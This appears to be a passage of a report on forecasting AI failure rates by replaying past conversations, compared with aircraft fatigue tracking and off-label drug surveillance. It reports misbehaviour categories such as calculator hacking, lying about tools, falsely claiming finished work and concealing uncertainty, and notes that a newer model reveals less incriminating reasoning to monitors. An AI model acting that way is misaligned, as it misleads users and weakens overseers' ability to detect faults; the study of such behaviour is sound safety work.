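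For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, the researchers concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

With calculator hacking, the new model failed in a new way on the kinds of questions people had asked before. Replaying old conversations is a good way to find such failures, but it cannot sample uses that have not yet appeared.

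### Changed conversations or an imperfect simulation?

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of the real service. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by also having it answer, in the simulation, conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. For each category there were then three rates:

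- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation
- S, from GPT-5.4 answering its own conversations in the simulation
- A, the actual rate after release

The total error is then the product of two parts:

F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

The model and the simulated environment are the same in F and S, so F/S measures the effect of the change in conversations. S/A compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the effect of the simulated environment. These effects can partly cancel. If F were 10, S were 20 and A were 15, the change in conversations would halve the forecast and the simulated environment would raise it by a third, so the forecast would be two-thirds of A.

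Flaws in the simulated environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect this was mainly because the simulation generated replies through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools such as web search were also hard to reproduce because their results change over time.

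OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence that simulation has improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the median error for disallowed content was only 1.2-fold. This result does not show whether simulation has become equally good for failures that involve tools, such as calculator hacking.

### What the 2.5-fold limit shows about drift

Usage drift may be a bigger problem than the split suggests, because the two sets of conversations were only six to fifteen weeks apart. The GPT-5.2 conversations took place between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations between 12 and 26 March. An error of up to 2.5-fold is considerable over such a short period. A developer that expected 10 failures per 100,000 replies could see 25, even if the simulation had no faults.

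Drift may not have caused all of that error either. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations contain each model's own earlier replies. Part of F/S could therefore come from how those replies shaped the conversations, even if people brought the same problems to both models.

The study also excluded the traffic that was probably changing fastest: ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Its forecasts therefore did not reflect the rapid growth of Codex. The 2.5-fold limit is good evidence about ordinary consumer chat over a few months, but almost no evidence about the move to agents.

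Even within consumer chat, the researchers had to decide how far back to sample. A long period covers more seasons and more varied uses, while the latest weeks are more like the traffic the new model will receive. They chose long periods but later found variation within single deployments, which suggests to them that recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

Even recent data can be poorly timed. A sample from the two weeks before the US tax deadline would contain far too many tax questions to represent the use of a model released in May. A developer could make separate forecasts from the latest month and from the same season a year earlier. The difference between them would give some idea of how much the forecast depends on the time of year.

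### Conversations two to three years old

WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, makes a longer comparison possible. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared failure rates in 19 categories with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

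Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This margin is wide, but the old conversations still helped to distinguish rare failures from common ones, because failure rates ranged across categories from about one in ten thousand replies or fewer to much higher.

For three of these models, Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent traffic. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent conversations. This is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy, considering how much the use of ChatGPT changed in those years. WildChat was less useful for comparing models, however. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

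The conversations differ in more than age. WildChat's users were volunteers who knew their chats would become public, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Conversations collected last month might have produced similar errors if they were equally unusual.

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agents: claiming to have finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The errors in these categories averaged about 37 times those in the others. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to WildChat's lack of long tasks and tools.

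A few extreme errors probably account for much of that average. The six categories made up about a third of the predictions, and only 5% of all predictions missed by more than elevenfold. If each category had the same number of predictions, at least five in six predictions for agent-related failures were within elevenfold. Estimates from WildChat were therefore often usable as rough guides even for these failures, but a few were wrong by a very large factor, and a developer would not know in advance which ones.

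It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from old traffic. Calculator hacking and fabricated facts were among the largest errors even with recent conversations, and the artificial environment caused most of the largest errors in that study. The WildChat comparison suggests that forecasts get worse when people start to use agents, but it cannot separate the effect of changing requests from the effect of tools being hard to simulate.

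WildChat lets outsiders try the method without access to private conversations, but they usually can't read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. Sheahan and Carroll therefore repeated the test with this reasoning hidden from the grader. The average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

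### Simulating agents

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result affects what it does next. An untested model repeating a real task could delete real files, so Williams and colleagues had another model invent plausible results for the tool calls. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff.

The simulated tool results were unconvincing at first. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time of the task, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to some online services. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, its misbehaviour rates were also similar to the real ones. This is better evidence of the simulation's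 accuracy than how real the transcripts look.

The original transcript is most useful when the new model works much like the old one. If a user asked GPT-5.4 to fix one bug and the new model reorganises the whole program, the simulator has to invent far more. The simulation may therefore become less realistic just when a new model is about to change how people use agents. OpenAI's staff are also far from typical users of Codex.

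### Later forecasts and outside evidence

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but it could not fairly compare its published forecast for GPT-5.5 with the outcome because it had changed the simulation too much since making the forecast. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it will prioritise making such comparisons possible in future.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, the simulation predicted about as much disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5. It also predicted a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content and a drop of about 40% in bad answers about mental health. OpenAI compared a simulation of one model with a simulation of the other, which should cancel errors that affect both equally. But it used a loose threshold for statistical significance (0.1) and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real differences, such a test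 would flag about one by chance.

The next forecasts were hard to interpret because the graders may have missed some misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so the fall could reflect better behaviour, less visible misbehaviour or both. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. Still, Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the original study, as "deeply worried" about the declining usefulness of this reasoning for monitoring.

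Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the test with another developer's private conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54%, but left out the failure to beat the assumption of no change and the 21-fold error, which would have helped readers judge the test.

The nearest outside test comes from Nubank, a bank that uses AI agents for customer service. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial customers instead of replaying old conversations. It compares 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The versions' average simulated and real scores were highly correlated. This is weak statistical evidence because there were only four versions, and the researchers had used other real conversations with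 the agent to set up the simulator.

Artificial customers do have one advantage over recorded traffic, which is that they can try a new tool before release. The fourth version of Nubank's agent, for example, gained tools for looking up and changing a customer's delivery address. Recorded conversations with the earlier versions could show how often people had asked for this, but not how they would behave once the agent could do it. Someone still has to decide how many artificial customers should try the new tools and what they should ask for.

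## How does aviation deal with aircraft that are flown differently from their design assumptions?

Recorded conversations cannot show how people will use a tool they do not have yet. Aircraft engineers face a similar problem when an air force gives an aeroplane a new mission, or a new owner buys it for different work. But they can calculate much of the effect, because they know roughly how each kind of flying wears out metal. They developed many of their methods for calculating this wear after fatal accidents.

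### How flying wears out metal

A paper clip snaps after being bent back and forth enough times because of metal fatigue. Every gust, turn and landing bends an aircraft's structure slightly, and over thousands of flights tiny cracks form and grow. A wing can therefore break under a load it has carried many times before.

How fast cracks grow in an aircraft's structure depends on its usage spectrum, the mix of missions and loads it meets in service. Designers have to assume a spectrum before the aircraft has flown. If pilots later fly it lower or turn harder than the designers assumed, the cracks grow faster than expected.

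The simplest way to calculate the effect is the Palmgren–Miner sum, which the Swedish engineer Arvid Palmgren proposed in 1924 and the American Milton Miner applied to aircraft materials in 1945. For each flying condition, an engineer divides the hours flown, h, by the hours that would cause failure if the aircraft flew in no other condition, H. The damage is the total:

D = h1/H1 + h2/H2 + ... + hn/Hn

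The part should fail when D reaches 1. In an invented example, a wing would last 20,000 hours on mild missions but only 4,000 on severe ones. After 10,000 mild hours, D is 10,000/20,000 = 0.50, so half the wing's predicted life remains. If 3,000 of the 10,000 hours were severe instead, D is 7,000/20,000 + 3,000/4,000 = 1.10, and the wing has passed its predicted life. A logbook that recorded only total hours would show 10,000 in both cases.

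Dividing D by the total hours gives the average damage per hour, which is a weighted sum like the one for an AI system's overall failure rate. But damage to the metal is permanent, so D keeps rising from 1.10 even if the aircraft goes back to mild missions, whereas an AI system's failure rate would fall again if people stopped using it in a risky way.

The sum is only a rough guide. It is the same whatever the order of the loads, but the order can affect the damage. A heavy load can start a crack that later light loads extend, or sometimes slow the growth of an existing crack. Supposedly identical parts also fail at different times, so engineers divide the life they measure in a test by a "scatter factor". Lincoln, a US Air Force engineer, explains in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (2000) that the factor is usually four, but may need to be as high as 13 for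 some high-strength steel.

### The B-47 failures

The B-47 was the most numerous American nuclear bomber of the 1950s. Before accepting it, the Air Force checked that the structure could carry at least 150% of its design limit load. This check showed that the wing could survive one very large load, but not whether it could survive thousands of smaller ones. Nobody had specified how many hours the aircraft should last, according to Negaard's *The History of the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program* (1980).

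Boeing designed the B-47 to bomb from high altitude. As Soviet defences improved, crews began to fly low to avoid radar, doing so extensively from the second half of 1957. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Reach of the Stratojet* describes one manoeuvre in which the pilot approached at low level, pulled up into a half loop and released the bomb partway through. The air below 1,000 feet was also more turbulent than at high altitude.

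On 13 March 1958, two B-47s broke up in the air, after 2,077 and 2,418 flight hours. Three more had broken up by 15 April, each with fewer than 1,500 hours. Negaard attributes one of the five losses to a pilot who exceeded the aircraft's limits and the other four to structural fatigue.

Changes to the B-47 itself were probably also a cause, along with the new missions. Successive versions had become much heavier, with more powerful engines and rockets to help them take off. Negaard considers the changes in use more important, but nobody had measured the loads well enough to say how much each contributed. The cost of a serious study had been hard to justify as long as the bomber did its job.

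The Air Force banned B-47s from low-level flying, apart from take-off and landing, until they passed an inspection of their critical points. It then reinforced 1,622 aircraft. To find out how long the repairs would last, three laboratories put B-47s through repeated loads based on real missions. The fuselage of Boeing's test aircraft failed after only 1,275 simulated hours, although engineers had expected the wing to be the weak point. The laboratories were supposed to apply identical loads, yet Lincoln reports significant differences between their results.

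The head of the bomber force asked what the failures implied for other aircraft, and later in 1958 the Air Force set up its Aircraft Structural Integrity Program. Repeated-load tests became a standard requirement for new aircraft, and the Air Force began recording the loads on aircraft in service.

Even a test with the right loads could not rule out an early failure. An F-111 lost a wing in December 1969 after about 100 flight hours, although a test structure had survived 16,000 simulated hours. The cause was a manufacturing flaw that inspectors had missed. The Air Force then adopted "damage tolerance", in which engineers assume that a part may already contain a crack, calculate how fast it would grow and schedule inspections to find it before the part fails.

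### Firefighting aircraft

Forty years after the B-47 failures, American firefighters were flying old military aircraft with much less engineering support. On 17 June 2002, a C-130A transport built in the 1950s lost both wings while dropping fire retardant near Walker, California, killing its crew of three. A month later, a 1944 P4Y naval patrol aircraft lost a wing over a fire in Colorado, killing both people on board.

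The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents and a similar one from 1994. In each case it identified fatigue cracking as the probable cause and inadequate maintenance procedures as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) discusses the changed use at length, although it is not part of the formal cause.

The letter cites a 1974 study by NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which compared firefighting aircraft with commercial transports. Manoeuvres put loads of 2.0 to 2.4 times the force of gravity on the firefighting aircraft almost 1,000 times as often as on the transports. NASA warned that the structures of firefighting aircraft should be expected to wear out sooner.

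The Canadian company Conair counted each hour of firefighting by its modified version of the Fokker F27 airliner as 5.7 hours of ordinary transport. An inspection due every 5,700 hours in airline service would therefore be due every 1,000 hours of firefighting.

Hawkins and Powers, the company that owned both aircraft lost in 2002, lacked the expertise for such an analysis. It maintained the P4Y according to military manuals from the 1950s, and the C-130A according to Air Force instructions from its transfer in 1988. The manuals and instructions required general visual inspections, but a metal plate covered the 12-inch crack in the C-130A and the retardant tanks obscured the 21-inch crack in the P4Y.

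The C-130A had flown 19,547 hours for the military, and the Air Force had refurbished its wings and centre section about 1,500 hours before retiring it. The refurbishment had been enough for the Air Force to keep flying the aircraft, but not for the harsher non-military work that followed, and the aircraft broke up after only 2,316 hours of that work.

The NTSB accepted that fighting fires from the air is dangerous, but it did not accept that wings coming off was unavoidable. It recommended that maintenance programmes take account of the original design, all previous flight hours and the loads of firefighting. Evidence that firefighting put severe loads on aircraft had existed for 28 years when the two aircraft broke up in 2002, but the operators had no way to convert it into inspection dates for their own aircraft.

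### Equivalent flight hours

The US Air Force now makes this conversion for every aircraft it owns. The requirements are in MIL-STD-1530 (Department of Defense, 2016), a standard that covers an aircraft's entire structure throughout its life. The Air Force's *Methodology for Determination of Equivalent Flight Hours* (2009) explains the calculation, based on an earlier edition of the standard.

Engineers survey the loads on aircraft in service and use the measurements to replace the load spectrum assumed in the design with a "baseline" spectrum. They also track each aircraft individually, using its recorded flights to calculate how far a crack would have grown at each critical location. They then look up how many hours of a reference spectrum would produce the same crack, which gives the aircraft's equivalent flight hours. Dividing these by its actual flight hours gives a severity factor,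 which is above 1 if the aircraft has had harder use than the reference.

In the Air Force's example, an aircraft has flown 5,000 hours and the calculated crack is 0.2 inches long.

| Reference spectrum | Hours to grow the same crack | Severity factor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, from measured use | 3,750 | 0.75 |
| Full-scale fatigue test | 7,500 | 1.5 |

This aircraft has been used less severely than the baseline assumes, so its next inspection can be delayed. But its use has been more severe than the test. Under the guidance, a test should show a life of at least twice the equivalent hours that the fleet will reach. If aircraft like this one were retired at 8,000 hours, they would have 12,000 equivalent hours, and the test would have to show a life of 24,000 hours.

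If severity factors differ substantially from 1 at many locations, the baseline spectrum is out of date and engineers should derive a new one. If use is much harder than the test across a major component, the Air Force may need to run another full-scale test. Engineers should also find out why the use changed, such as a new training syllabus or a war, and ask the users whether they can fly fewer of the most damaging missions.

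A fleet average is not enough to schedule inspections. In another of the Air Force's illustrations, the average severity factor is 1.25, but individual aircraft range from 1.03 to 1.53. After 5,000 flight hours, the most severely used aircraft would have 7,650 equivalent hours and the least severely used 5,150.

When an inspection finds no crack, engineers typically assume that one remains at the size the inspection method can reliably detect. Similarly, when a test produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is still above zero.

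Structural failures in Air Force aircraft had become extremely rare by 2000, according to Lincoln. Tracking is probably only part of the reason, since engineers had also changed materials, designs and inspections.

### What gaps in the record do

The Air Force's standard requires recorders to capture valid data from at least 90% of flying. The missing hours can change the damage estimate considerably. Suppose the recorder in the invented example captured 7,000 mild hours and 2,000 severe ones, but missed another 1,000. The recorded damage is 0.85. If the missing hours were mild, the true figure is 0.90, and if they were severe, it is 1.10. Engineers can assume the missing hours were severe and inspect early, but they cannot assume those hours caused no damage.

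Sometimes the missing flight records are from an earlier owner. Nobody had a record of how many hours the P4Y flew for the Navy, so even a complete record of its firefighting flights would not have shown how much of its service life remained.

Different organisations may also see different parts of an aircraft's use. Some tankers fought fires under government contract for about three months a year and did civil work for the other nine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, oversaw only the civil flights. The NTSB pointed out that this oversight would have limited value if it did not account for the damage done during the firefighting season.

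News of a change in use can also fail to reach the people who need it. Lincoln describes the failure of a T-38 training jet after the Air Force's training command had dramatically changed how it used the aircraft. The command had not told the engineers responsible for maintenance, so they did not change the inspection intervals.

### The limit of validity

Large American airliners also have a fixed limit, introduced by the FAA in a 2010 rule to address widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks develop across a structure. The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains that these cracks are typically too small at first for normal inspections to find reliably. The damage is certain to occur eventually if nobody intervenes.

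The manufacturer therefore has to show, with test evidence and analysis, that the damage will not occur before the aeroplane reaches a stated age. That age is the limit of validity of the engineering data behind the aeroplane's maintenance programme. Once the aeroplane reaches it, the airline must stop flying it unless the FAA has approved an extended limit. The lack of evidence that the aeroplane is still safe is enough to ground it, even if nobody has proved that it has become dangerous.

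The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) expresses the limit in flight hours, flight cycles (a take-off and a landing) or both. An hour of rough flying therefore counts the same as an hour of smooth flying. This is reasonable for airliners, which mostly do similar work, but it would be a poor substitute for tracking each aircraft individually when missions change.

### What AI developers could adopt

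AI developers could track use separately for each deployment, such as one company's assistant with its own instructions, tools and memory settings. If one customer switched from drafting emails to trading shares, the average over all customers might barely change, but separate tracking would reveal the switch. The developer could then check whether its safety test had covered anything similar. With these records, the developer could also decide for each deployment when a test result expires, for example when untested uses exceed a set share of the total.

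Limiting a model's hours or conversations would make less sense, because its parameters do not wear out with use.

The most important thing AI developers lack is an established equivalent of aviation's damage law, a rule for calculating how much damage a given use causes. Firefighting and passenger flights are very different jobs, but both bend the wing, and engineers can measure the bending and calculate its effect on a crack. If a customer's users switch from asking about recipes to asking about medicines, developers can use a log to count how many requests have changed, but someone has to test the model on questions about medicines to estimate how many more answers will be dangerous.

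Developers might be able to measure how failure rates change with the length of a conversation, the number of tools or the amount of human supervision, then use the results to estimate the risk of a new use. They would need a separate estimate for each kind of failure, just as aircraft engineers calculate crack growth separately for each critical location. But a relationship that holds for coding and travel planning may not hold for medical advice, so these estimates would be more useful for deciding what to test first than for replacing tests.

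Aircraft engineers had a rule for calculating fatigue damage, but they still needed a full-scale test to discover the B-47's weak fuselage. AI developers have no comparable rule, so they have a stronger reason to test again when use changes, whether or not anyone requires them to.

Open-weight models resemble the surplus air tankers more than the Air Force's tracked fleet. New owners modify the models for new purposes, often without technical support, and the original developer cannot see how those owners use them. The NTSB recommended that the FAA collect safety information about surplus military aircraft and pass it on to later owners. A similar service for open-weight models could warn people about newly discovered failures without recording what anyone does with their copy.

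## How does medicine watch over drugs used outside their approved purpose?

Medicines, like aircraft, are often used in ways that nobody tested beforehand. In the United States, a company must convince the national regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that a drug is safe and effective for a stated purpose before selling it. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that a drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for that particular use, even if it has side effects. The judgement therefore does not carry over to another disease, a higher dose or a different kind of patient. Doctors call such uses off-label.

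### Why doctors go beyond the label

The FDA regulates drugs and their makers, but the states regulate doctors. In *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a report for the US Congress, Bodie (2021) explains that a licensed doctor may therefore prescribe an approved drug for almost any purpose. Companies, however, may not directly promote off-label uses. In 2018, for example, AstraZeneca settled a Texas case over allegations that it had promoted the antipsychotic Seroquel for children when the label covered only adults.

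Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe a drug outside its approved purpose. The approved treatments may have failed, or none may exist. Trials have usually left out children and pregnant women to protect them, so a doctor who treats these patients may have little choice but to go beyond the label. Treatment can also last much longer than the trial, as when patients spend years taking a drug that the company tested for eight weeks.

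Some uses stay untested because nobody has a financial reason to test them. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85% of the 24 million US prescriptions in 2019 were for other conditions, mainly insomnia. Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia that year, roughly ten times the typical cost of the trials behind an approval. Manufacturers would lose sales if a trial failed, and competitors could share the gains if it succeeded, because trazodone is generic. A professional body for sleep medicine advises against using it for insomnia, but two systematic reviews conclude that it works.

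### How common and how risky is it?

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) gives the best-known estimate of how often doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. It found that about 21% of prescriptions in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribed for chronic pain and bipolar disorder, the off-label share was 83%. The data came from a survey in which 3,500 US doctors reported on the patients they saw during two consecutive workdays each quarter. The study covered the 100 most used drugs and 60 others chosen at random, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006).

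A newer estimate depends heavily on the definition of off-label use. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million prescriptions from a survey of US households between 2016 and 2021. They found that 25% were off-label if a prescription counted as on-label whenever the patient had any condition on the drug's label. The share rose to about 44% if the condition linked to that particular prescription had to be on the label. The share varies even more between settings. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of prescribing to children, found shares from 3.3% outside hospitals in Italy to 94% in a newborn intensive care unit in Ireland.

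Off-label use can also begin soon after approval. Kadiyala and colleagues cite a study in which as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions were off-label within six months.

Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, 2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions, to find out whether off-label use is riskier. The table gives harmful reactions per 10,000 months of treatment. The last column compares each group with on-label use, adjusting for other differences, with a 95% confidence interval.

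| Use | Reactions per 10,000 months | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | not given | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

The overall rate of 13.2 is an average of the on-label and off-label rates, weighted by treatment time. Off-label use must therefore have accounted for about a tenth of the treatment time and about one in seven of the reactions.

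The last row suggests that the extra risk comes from a lack of evidence rather than a lack of approval, although its interval includes a risk up to 38% higher than that of on-label use. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 80.9% of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence.

Part of the difference may come from the patients. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* (2015), the pharmacist Tobias Dreischulte points out that people who receive off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable, which may be why trials excluded them. A much smaller Italian study, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found no overall difference, with 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones leading to a reaction. Children who took two or three off-label drugs had far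 higher odds of a reaction than those who took none, but they may have been sicker to begin with.

### Fenfluramine and phentermine

The most famous failure involved two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved each for use on its own, but doctors commonly prescribed them together as "fen-phen". According to NEJM Clinician (1997), US prescriptions for the drugs exceeded 18 million in 1996.

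Doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota saw their first case of heart-valve damage in a fen-phen patient around mid-1996, according to The Pharma Letter's *Heart disease link to diet drugs prompts FDA action*. In a New York Times account reproduced by Dartmouth's Chance project, a patient happened to mention to her heart surgeon that she had taken fen-phen. He asked the clinic's pharmacy whether anyone had reported that it caused valve problems, and was told no. The clinic then saw more such patients. One of its doctors also learned of similar cases at a medical centre in Fargo, North Dakota, where technicians had become suspicious while doing ultrasound scans of patients' hearts.

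*Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly et al., 1997) described the 24 women seen at the two centres, who had taken the combination for about a year on average. The cases became public on 8 July 1997 (CDC, *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine*, 1997), and the FDA wrote to 700,000 doctors and institutions asking for reports of more cases. An FDA advisory described 33 women, six of whom had needed surgery. On 15 September, about 14 months after the Mayo Clinic's first case, the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine and the closely related dexfenfluramine.

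Klein, in *Anorectic drugs and valvular heart disease*, called the withdrawal prudent but wrote that nobody yet knew whether the drugs caused valve disease or how common it was. Doctors also had hardly any information about how often people with obesity had leaky valves without taking the drugs. *Valve Disease and Diet Pills* cites a study of 4,352 healthy young adults in which 10.9% had some leakage through one heart valve, nearly always mild. A mild leak in a fen-phen patient was therefore weak evidence that the drugs had caused it. The first cases stood out because the damage was severe and looked unusual.

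Phentermine stayed on the market, so combining it with fenfluramine may not have been the main problem. The combination's popularity had led many people to take fenfluramine, often for months. A new use can reveal a fault that the approved product already had, as well as create a new one.

### What spontaneous reports can show

The FDA learns of many side effects from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without harm. Analysts therefore compare a drug's reports with those for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

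| | Valve damage | Other side effects | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

PRR = (20/500) / (400/100,000) = 4% / 0.4% = 10

Valve damage appears ten times as often in reports about this drug as in reports about the others. That would be a good reason to investigate, but the ratio does not measure risk. If twice as many people started taking the drug in the same way, both numbers in its row would double and the ratio would still be 10, even though twice as many patients would have damaged valves. If an official warning prompted doctors to report 40 more old cases, the ratio would rise to about 28 without any change in the drug's effects.

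The ratio can also be high because of the illness being treated rather than the drug. *A disproportionality analysis of FDA adverse event reporting system (FAERS) events* found a PRR of nearly 400 for blood clots in stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, among reports about the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor. Doctors often give ticagrelor to people who have just received a stent, and most people who take other drugs don't have one.

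A report of an adverse reaction may not include the reason the patient took the drug. In *Methylphenidate off-label use and safety*, a French study of a drug for attention disorders, two specialists had to review each report to decide whether the use was off-label. According to the review *Current insights into the safety and adverse effects of methylphenidate*, 43% of the off-label reports about children described a serious reaction, compared with 31% of the on-label ones. Off-label use may be more dangerous, but the difference may also arise because doctors are less willing to report minor reactions to drugs they prescribed off-label.

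### Health records, prescription counts and lists of gaps

Active surveillance can detect harm even when nobody suspects the drug. In the FDA's Sentinel system, the agency asks a question, such as how many people had a stroke after starting a certain drug, and insurers and health-care organisations search their own records for the answer. These records include patients who came to no harm, so analysts can calculate a rate of harm. However, Kadiyala and colleagues point out that widely used insurance claims databases do not link each prescription to the condition it was for. Analysts may be able to see that a drug's users have more strokes without being able to tell which use is responsible.

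The Quebec study avoided this problem because its doctors used an experimental record system. *Detection of adverse drug events in e-prescribing and administrative health data* explains that the system required a reason for every new drug, and another if the doctor stopped it or changed the dose. Only 110 doctors used the system. They also chose the reason from a list of the drug's known on-label and off-label uses, so a doctor prescribing it for a new use might have had to pick the closest one listed. Anthropic's catalogue of occupational tasks has the same weakness.

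Even good records can mislead. The FDA approved hormone replacement therapy for symptoms of the menopause, but doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease because observational studies suggested that it would. A randomised trial later found that it increased both heart disease and breast cancer. One likely explanation is that the women who chose the treatment were healthier than those who did not, a bias that more data of the same kind would not have corrected.

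Drug-utilisation studies, which track who receives a drug and how this changes, are the closest medical equivalent to measuring a usage mix. I.M. Matters' *Increase in gabapentin dispensing highlights need for awareness of adverse effects* (2025) reports that gabapentin prescriptions rose from 24 million in 2010 to 59 million in 2024. NEJM Clinician reports that the share of older Americans with an antipsychotic prescription rose from 2.7% in 2015 to 4% in 2024. Pharmacies that serve long-term care homes accounted for about a third of the increase, which suggests that doctors were prescribing the drugs to treat the behaviour of people with dementia. This off-label use raises the risk of stroke and early death. The pharmacy data don't include diagnoses or outcomes, so the researchers had to infer the purpose from where the prescriptions went.

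In the European Union, a company that applies to sell a new medicine must submit a risk-management plan. The plan must list known and suspected risks, as well as important missing information, such as the drug's effects in pregnancy or over many years. The company must also explain how it will fill the gaps or limit the danger. The list helps investigators decide where to look first, but it can only include gaps that somebody has thought of.

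An AI developer could publish such a list with each model. It might include conversations with teenagers, exchanges of more than a hundred messages, and agents that can make payments. Publishing it would take little effort, and a company about to build a product for schools could use it to see which tests it still needed to run.

### Chatbots without a label

People already use general-purpose chatbots as if they were medical products, asking about symptoms and medicines, and some turn to ChatGPT in a suicidal crisis. US law generally treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore falls under FDA regulation, but a general chatbot might have the same conversation with the same person without any FDA review. In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental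 health devices that use generative AI, but a committee on devices can do little about products sold without medical claims.

"Off-label" does not quite describe such use, because a general chatbot has no medical label to depart from. The legal protection for doctors does not fit either. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) lets them use a marketed device for any condition, but only within a genuine practitioner-patient relationship. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine may have no practitioner involved.

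Some researchers still find the term "off-label" useful. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, recommend in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that developers test health AI for "off-label reliance" as well as for its intended use. But they compare monitoring after release to hospitals' reviews of their own clinicians and routine checks on imaging equipment. A clinician is arguably a better comparison than a drug, because clinicians and chatbots both do many kinds of work. However, a hospital can look up which patients a doctor treated and how they fared, whereas the data needed to monitor AI may be held by separate organisations, as Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. They also doubt that complaints and serious incidents would be enough to monitor such systems.

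Monitoring is weak even for AI products with a stated medical purpose. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose separate statistical tests for a change in the patients and for a fall in the tool's accuracy. They leave out language models because monitoring is still unsolved for simpler tools, such as those that predict a diagnosis, where the correct answer often becomes available late or never.

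Drugs and chatbots differ most clearly in what can be known about their use. The professional who writes a prescription is responsible for it and has a diagnosis in mind, and health records may later show what happened to the patient. A chatbot's developer has the full text of every conversation on its own service, far more detail about use than any pharmacy has. But the developer has to guess who is ill and rarely learns whether they recovered.

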